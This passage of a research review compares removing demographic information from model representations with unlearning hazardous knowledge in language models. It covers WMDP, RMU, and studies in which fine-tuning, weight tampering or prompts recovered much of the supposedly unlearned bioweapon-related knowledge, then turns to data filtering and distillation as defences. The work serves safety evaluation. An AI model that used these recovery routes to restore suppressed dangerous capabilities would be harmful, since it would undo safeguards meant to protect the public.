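Both gaps shrank as race became harder to recover. The balanced data give clearer evidence because erasure hardly reduced sentiment accuracy there. On the skewed data, accuracy fell to 58%, which is close to guessing, so the classifier treated the groups alike partly because it hardly distinguished anyone. The parity gap there also rose from 0.020 to 0.067 during the last stage of erasure, so less leakage did not always mean fairer decisions. If no observer can recover race with more than 55% accuracy, the parity gap cannot exceed 0.10, and both values are below that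 limit.

The true-positive gap stopped falling at about 0.09, and a short calculation suggests why. Let a be the difference between the dialect groups in the share of happy tweets labelled correctly, and b the same difference for sad tweets. If the test data contain equal numbers of happy and sad tweets in each dialect, the parity gap is |a − b|/2 and the difference in overall accuracy is |a + b|/2. The combined true-positive gap is the square root of (a² + b²)/2, so

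(true-positive gap)² = (parity gap)² + (accuracy gap)²

On the balanced data, this gives an accuracy gap of 0.083 before erasure and 0.088 afterwards. Erasure nearly equalized how often the classifier labelled each group's tweets happy, but the classifier remained almost 9 points more accurate for one dialect than for the other. Vectors that are independent of race can still produce this gap, because they may carry less information about sentiment in one dialect. This may also explain why the fairest tweet classifiers in Shen and colleagues' comparison, which also used DeepMoji, all had gaps between 9 and 10 points.

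For the task of predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, erasing race reduced the parity gap from 0.219 to 0.006 and the true-positive gap from 0.211 to 0.042. Erasing gender from BERT's vectors for biographies reduced the true-positive gap from 0.157 to 0.046, but the parity gap, averaged over 28 professions, fell only from 0.020 to 0.015.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with complete removal. If it is a simple average across the 28 professions, the total variation distance between the professions predicted for men and for women is 28 × 0.0147 / 2, or about 0.21. An observer who saw only the predicted profession could then guess gender with a balanced accuracy of about 60%. Yet Akbari and colleagues report that probes perform close to chance after full erasure. They may have measured fairness at an earlier stage of erasure, or the probes may have failed to detect some of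 the remaining gender information.

Simai and colleagues improved fairness on tweets by a similar amount and preserved more accuracy. At a parity gap of about 0.03, a classifier using BERT vectors after their erasure predicted sentiment correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 60% and 67% for Obliviator's two versions. They still caution that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", because an attribute can be entangled with information the task needs.

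### Medical images

The question matters in medicine because models can recognize traits in scans that doctors cannot. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that neural networks can identify patients' recorded race from images such as chest X-rays. A model that detects disease might therefore use race as a shortcut, for example by learning that one group was diagnosed less often in the training data.

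*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) tested disease models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images. The researchers froze each model's feature extractor and trained a new final layer to predict the patient's age, race and sex. The features contained substantial information about these traits, and the disease models also performed unequally across groups. Correcting the models for demographic shortcuts reduced the gaps on data like the training data, but the corrections that worked best there were not reliably the fairest at new hospitals. Models that encoded less demographic information were often fairer in the new settings. This is some of the best support for using leakage as a warning sign, since a hospital usually cannot test a model on its own patients before buying it.

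A model can leak demographic information and perform unequally across groups without one causing the other. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a linear probe on a chest X-ray model identified demographic traits better than three experienced radiologists did on the same 480 images. The model's diagnoses were also consistently biased. But groups can differ in age, disease prevalence, or image quality, and any of these differences could produce unequal errors even if the model never used race.

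Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tried to separate these explanations using two public datasets. Resampling the test data to make the racial groups more comparable removed part of the difference in error rates. They also inspected the models' features and trained models to predict disease and demographic traits together. They conclude that a probe, which retrains a final layer to predict race, cannot establish whether the disease model uses race. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, also treat whether a model encodes patient characteristics and whether it uses them as separate questions.

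Comparing models that encode a trait to different degrees can show whether leakage predicts discriminatory decisions. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes measuring the correlation between encoding strength and the fairness gap, and applies this to chest X-rays and skin conditions. If the gap grows with encoding strength, the model is probably using the trait, or something closely tied to it, as a shortcut. If the gap stays the same, removing the trait is unlikely to narrow it.

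*Drop the shortcuts* found that randomly altering the training images improved fairness and made race harder to detect. This is consistent with a link between leakage and discriminatory decisions, but the alterations may also have improved fairness by stopping the model from relying on other shortcuts, such as marks that a hospital's equipment leaves on its images.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* studied ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex accurately, including at a second institution, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggest that the models inferred race from other patient characteristics that differed between racial groups. If so, removing everything that predicts race could delete medically useful information.

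### When removal makes decisions worse

If a disease is more common in one group, removing all information about group membership can cause errors that an accurate model would not make. Suppose 200 of 1,000 older patients and 50 of 1,000 younger patients are ill. A perfect model flags exactly those 250 people and satisfies equalized odds. If an encoder removes all information about age, any model that uses its vectors must flag the same share of older and younger patients.

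Suppose the model flags 125 people in each age group. Even at its best, it misses 75 of the 200 older patients who are ill and falsely flags 75 healthy younger ones. The gap in true-positive rates between the groups rises from 0 to 37.5 percentage points. Errors of this kind are unavoidable under Zhao and Gordon's base-rate bound.

No choice of threshold solves the problem. If p is the share of a group that is ill, the share that the model flags is

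p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

If the two error rates are equal across groups, as equalized odds requires, but the share of ill patients, p, differs, the model can flag the same share of each group only if its true-positive rate equals its false-positive rate. It would then flag ill and healthy patients equally often, so it would be useless for telling them apart.

In hiring, some of these errors may correct biased labels, but that argument is much weaker when the label is a confirmed illness. A hospital may still want to stop a model from relying on age or sex instead of signs of illness in the image, but it needs to compare missed diagnoses in each group before and after removal.

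### Larger language models

Recent work on larger models also finds that leakage does not always predict outcomes. In the toxicity experiment described earlier, Simai and colleagues edited the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained new probes to detect toxicity. They also ran a topic classifier that had been trained on the unedited states, and compared its true-positive rates on toxic and non-toxic prompts. Toxicity is not a demographic trait, but the comparison has the same structure as one between demographic groups.

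| Edit | New probe's accuracy on toxicity | True-positive gap in topic classification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 0.195 |
| Matching the groups' averages | 99.2% | 0.121 |
| Adding a fixed direction | 100.0% | 0.194 |
| Matching averages and covariances | 71.3% | 0.160 |
| Simai and colleagues' encoder and decoder | 77.1% | 0.080 |

Matching the averages left toxicity almost perfectly detectable, yet it produced a smaller gap than the edit with the lowest leakage. The new probe could learn to use whatever pattern remained, but the old topic classifier's weights did not change. Leakage is therefore more informative about classifiers that may be trained later than about one already in use.

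Chat models may have no separate classifier to inspect, and their bias can depend on how a request is worded. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its review of the field that internal measures can disagree with one another, and that an internal bias score can change without any change in behaviour. The alternative is to test the models' answers directly, as Keita and colleagues did with résumés, which requires no access to internal states.

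### Choosing what to measure

An employer that runs one fixed classifier can count invitations and errors for men and women directly. A probe adds little to those counts, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues urge researchers to concentrate on measuring decisions directly. Orgad and colleagues are more favourable to internal measures, but they agree that a bias found only in a representation is a theoretical harm until someone connects it to a task.

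Leakage is the more useful measure for a job board that sells vectors, because the board cannot examine decisions that its customers have not yet made. Leakage also matters to an employer that plans to retrain its classifier or reuse the encoder for another job, because an outcome test covers only the classifier, applicants and fairness criterion that the employer tested.

An employer that wants to know whether its classifier uses gender could change the gender encoded in each vector and see whether the decision changes. Simai and colleagues' decoder can make this change by reconstructing a vector with a different gender. When they converted women's BERT vectors, an existing gender classifier labelled 99.9% of them as men's, while an existing profession classifier was still right 78% of the time.

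In the two-number example, reversing the sign of z₁ would change none of the first employer's decisions and all of the second's. But the test can miss discrimination through correlated features. If a classifier penalizes career breaks and the conversion leaves them in place, no decision will change, even though the employer may be rejecting more women. The employer would still have to compare its invitation rates for women and men.

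## What does demographic leakage imply for claims that a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge?

A language model can stop giving dangerous answers while its weights still hold the knowledge needed to produce them, much as an encoder's vectors can still reveal gender when the adversary used in training can't detect it. Researchers who tested this found that, for most unlearning methods, further training restored most of the lost accuracy. But this knowledge is stored in the model's weights, whereas demographic information comes from each input. A customer who can only send prompts can usually recover much less of the hazardous knowledge than someone who has the weights.

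Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove particular knowledge or abilities. Interest in it grew from privacy regulation, and early methods mostly tried to erase individual records or facts. For safety, the target is a whole field, such as the biology that would help someone build a weapon. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around refusals, and a model without the knowledge would have nothing to reveal when that happens.

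### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The original version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, experts wrote questions about neighbouring knowledge and removed any that seemed sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

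Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, which later papers call RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It works on activations, the numbers that a layer of the model computes as it reads. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

|activations on hazardous text − target|² + α × |activations on ordinary text − original activations|²

The first term pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a target that should be useless for answering questions. The first version of the method set this target in a direction meant to represent a novice's lack of knowledge, but the version that became standard uses a random direction. The second term keeps the model's processing of ordinary text unchanged, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

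The method cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where random guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although scores on its virology and computer security questions dropped sharply. Li and colleagues then trained linear probes on every layer to pick out the correct answers. The probes did only slightly better than chance on new questions, so Li and colleagues concluded that the method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

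Unlearning is still usually judged by accuracy. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both measure unlearning of hazardous knowledge by scores on WMDP and MMLU. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that methods of this kind assume a model's answers to held-out questions show what knowledge remains.

Even a chance-level score on WMDP is hard to interpret. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that knows nothing about the subject but has learned to do this could therefore score well above 25%. An unlearned model that scores 25% isn't using even this cue, so its score may reflect disrupted processing of the questions rather than ignorance. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the paper's finding that models that had never read the hazardous text scored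 higher on the multiple-choice questions than models that had read it and then learned to suppress it.

### How much knowledge came back

Who's Harry Potter, a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books, was an early example of a model that appeared to have forgotten more than it had. In its developers' tests, its writing scored 77% lower than the original model's for familiarity with the books. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that it still answered Harry Potter trivia questions about as well as the original, and that linear probes recovered the answers to easy questions equally well from both models. The familiarity score was higher when a model used names and terms from the books, which the unlearning method had specifically taught the model to avoid. Some of the forgetting did generalize, since the model's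 familiarity score also stayed below the original's in Spanish and Russian.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied the strict standard of removal, zero mutual information, to the weights themselves. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If Y is the correct answer and W is the model's weights after unlearning, the fact is gone only if

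I(W;Y) = 0

In other words, if the correct answer had been 1949, training followed by unlearning would have produced the same weights, apart from random variation.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test for hidden facts. They chose facts that are almost no help in guessing one another and made a model unlearn all of them. Then they trained the model on some of the facts and asked it about the others. That training could not have taught the model the remaining answers, so if it did better than guessing, some of those facts must still have been in its weights.

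The study tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The questions covered the dates of historical events, general knowledge, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. After the extra training, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model given the same training. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing is right 25% of the time. If the original scored 70%, for example, a model 88% as accurate would score about 62%, which is 81% of the original's margin over guessing.

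The need to preserve the model's other abilities doesn't explain why unlearning failed. On the questions about dates, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but accuracy on the unlearned dates was still high after the extra training.

The result was different when the researchers taught the model new facts, the birthdays of invented people, and then made it unlearn them. For two of the three methods, they recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. If the original model knew nearly every birthday, that is about one correct answer in three, close to the 31% reached by a model that had never learned them. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that tests using recently added facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training.

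*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) distinguishes knowledge that returns when a tester changes only the prompt from knowledge that returns when the tester can alter the model's weights or activations. It compares eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, which scored 70% on the biology questions and 0.78 on a test of conversation quality before unlearning.

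| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Highest score, prompt changed | Highest score, model altered | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
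| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

For seven of the eight methods, altering the model raised its score to between 57% and 71%. Tamper Attack Resistance stayed at 36%, but that model often struggled to write fluently, so the low score is poor evidence that the method removed only the hazardous knowledge. The first column can be very misleading, since Erasure of Language Memory had the lowest score after unlearning and the highest after tampering in Che and colleagues' tests. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), which introduced that method, had presented near-random scores and resistance to attack as signs of success.

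Part of the increase may come from new learning, because some of the tests trained the models on biology papers. Deeb and Roger's design largely avoids this problem and led to the same conclusion.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* is the closest to a fresh-probe experiment among several 2026 studies that looked inside unlearned models. It studied classifiers that had unlearned whole categories and found that new linear probes could still recognize those categories from the models' internal features. The unlearning methods had mainly changed the final layer and left the features beneath it intact, which resembles the superficial debiasing that Orgad and colleagues found. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) lists several other recent studies with similar findings.

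Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to detect suppressed knowledge without recovering it. They measured how adding a subject's name to a question changed a model's internal state. For subjects the model knew, these changes pointed in similar directions from one question to the next, while for unknown subjects the directions were scattered. The measure distinguished questions about Harry Potter from questions about invented authors in all ten models tested.

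Across about 45 unlearned models, those with more scattered differences tended to reveal less when a prompt supplied related context (correlation about −0.5). But the direction of the relationship depended on the type of recovery test, so a good score on this measure doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

Unlearning can also leave signs that a model still recognizes the subject. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes models that treat words from the unlearned material as a trigger and give worse answers to harmless questions that contain them.

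### What the two problems have in common

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) links unlearning to debiasing in a single sentence, which cites a 2019 study by Gonen and Goldberg as a precedent for careful testing. That study showed that methods for debiasing word embeddings were not robust. The more detailed comparison with adversarial removal below is inferred from the two sets of experiments.

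A test that shapes training is a poor final test, as Elazar and Goldberg found with their adversary. RMU trains a model to change its activations on hazardous text, so probes on those activations will probably detect little, whatever the weights contain. Lynch and colleagues similarly criticised the familiarity score, which they thought especially favoured the method it was meant to evaluate.

Information that one kind of test misses may still be recoverable with another. For example, neural networks could still recover gender after linear erasure had stopped linear probes from detecting it. Deeb and Roger likewise note that probes do poorly on RMU models whose knowledge other tests can recover. The ranking of unlearning methods can also change with the test. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods that push a model's outputs away from the unwanted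 answers generally hold up better when someone retrains the model on the same subject, while methods that scramble internal representations hold up better against training on other subjects.

New data or further processing can expose information that survived removal. Song and Shmatikov's de-censoring attack used other people's photographs, and Deeb and Roger recovered some unlearned facts by training the model on others. The new data did not contain the recovered information in either case, but made it easier to extract.

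Recent work on unlearning has reached similar conclusions from separate evidence. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that suppressing knowledge more strongly does not necessarily remove it better. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that good results on ordinary questions do not show that a model can resist deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge.

### Where the comparison breaks down

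A probe on activations tests different things in demographic removal and in unlearning. An encoder receives a new applicant's gender with each job application and has to remove it each time. A buyer of the encoder's vectors receives nothing else, so the best possible probe would show everything the buyer could learn. A language model stores its knowledge of biology in its weights rather than receiving it in the question, so the activations for one question may lack a fact that the weights still hold. *Unmerge* (2026) uses this distinction by changing the weights, whereas methods such as LEACE edit activations while the model runs.

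The strict standard is also harder to test for weights. A researcher can estimate I(z;s) by sampling thousands of people, but I(W;Y) depends on how the weights would have differed if a fact had been different, and there is only one trained model to examine. Deeb and Roger address this by asking about many independent facts, but they warn that their test could miss facts that are hidden separately in the model, so it does not provide a certificate like FARE's.

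On the other hand, a developer can keep hazardous knowledge out of a language model's weights by excluding it from the training data, which leaves much less to recover. Choosing the training data can't keep gender out of an encoder's inputs, because the applications it later processes may still contain it. Song and Shmatikov's encoders revealed race even when they had been trained only on faces of a single race.

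Most of these studies code gender as a single label, while hazardous knowledge consists of many linked facts of unequal importance. A WMDP score weights every question equally. A model could lose 90% of the facts and keep the few that matter, or lose one essential fact and become useless to an attacker. Li and colleagues note that a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a workable plan.

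A model can also use linked facts to infer what it has lost. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tests this by suppressing a model's recall of a well-known algorithm, then asking the model to rediscover it with different amounts of help. If the model succeeds, it may have reasoned its way back or drawn on remaining memory, and its answer alone doesn't show which. Deeb and Roger's test can't settle such cases because it needs independent facts, which they say are hard to find for a skill such as programming.

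The two problems also differ in what an attacker can access. The nearest equivalent to a buyer of vectors is someone who downloads an open-weight model. A customer of a closed model, which runs on its developer's servers, normally sees only the model's answers.

### Is suppression enough for a closed model?

Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, whose developers could apply it before offering them to the public. Suppression may be enough for this purpose. Deeb and Roger accept that removal is more than safety strictly requires, since making the knowledge hard to reach may be enough. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) points out that recovery methods that require the weights do not work on closed models, unless the developer lets customers fine-tune them.

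Che and colleagues' results partly support this argument. When testers changed only the prompt, scores rose by 1 or 2 points for five of the eight methods and by 7 to 14 points for the other three. Some of these tests used the model's weights to calculate effective prompts, so an ordinary customer might do worse. But a customer might also find a better prompt than the testers did, because the highest score in any set of tests is only a lower limit on what is possible. The same is true of tests for demographic leakage.

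Che and colleagues recommend that evaluators alter the weights even when testing a closed model, to leave a margin of safety. In their experiments, retraining generally recovered more than the best prompt did, so it gave a cautious estimate of what unforeseen prompts might recover.

A developer that relies on suppression has to keep the weights secure and limit what it claims. Prompt tests can support the claim that the developer's tests could not extract the information through prompts, but not the claim that the model no longer contains it. Deeb and Roger ask researchers to state whether a method is meant to remove information or make it harder to access.

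### Keeping the knowledge out of the weights

O'Brien and colleagues avoided the need for unlearning by filtering the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens after removing documents related to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main dataset. The other filter used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed from the data for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

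The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They performed at chance on a version of WMDP that scores each possible answer separately, so that a model can't compare the options. They also substantially resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what the methods applied after training could withstand.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another model, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool might find such passages itself. Adding a suppression method reduced the models' use of the passages, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a helpful passage. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit for closed models, because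 a developer could give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive information and withhold it from everyone else.

They also acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much training, and suggest that an attacker would find good data harder to obtain than computing power. Their models were weaker than others of the same size. Filtering has not worked as well against toxic language, possibly because toxicity is a tendency that doesn't depend on precise facts.

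*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This gave a better balance between removing unwanted abilities and keeping useful ones, and it became more effective as models grew. The paper still calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because the classifier removes text related to a subject, not just the text that would make a model more dangerous.

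Filtering requires a developer to sort the whole training set and train a new model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a method that takes less work. They first tested whether a model that behaves as if it lacks some knowledge really lacks it. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and a "clean" model on English alone, then trained the first model to copy the clean model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster. But a new network that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the clean model did.

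A developer can therefore make a model suppress the knowledge and then train a new network on its outputs, a process called distillation. The new network learns to reproduce those outputs, so it mostly doesn't acquire knowledge that no longer affects them. To save computation, Lee and colleagues started the new network from a copy of the old one with its weights shrunk and mixed with random noise. More noise made the unwanted ability harder to relearn but required more training to restore the other abilities. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant to relearning as one trained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60–80% as much computation as training on filtered data and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

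Those results come from small models and use Korean or multiplication and division as stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. On WMDP, with a model of about 2 billion parameters, the method slowed relearning but reduced the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between usefulness and resistance to relearning. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the new network too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Distillation also depends on how well the first model suppresses the knowledge, because a new network that copies its outputs can learn any knowledge they still reveal.
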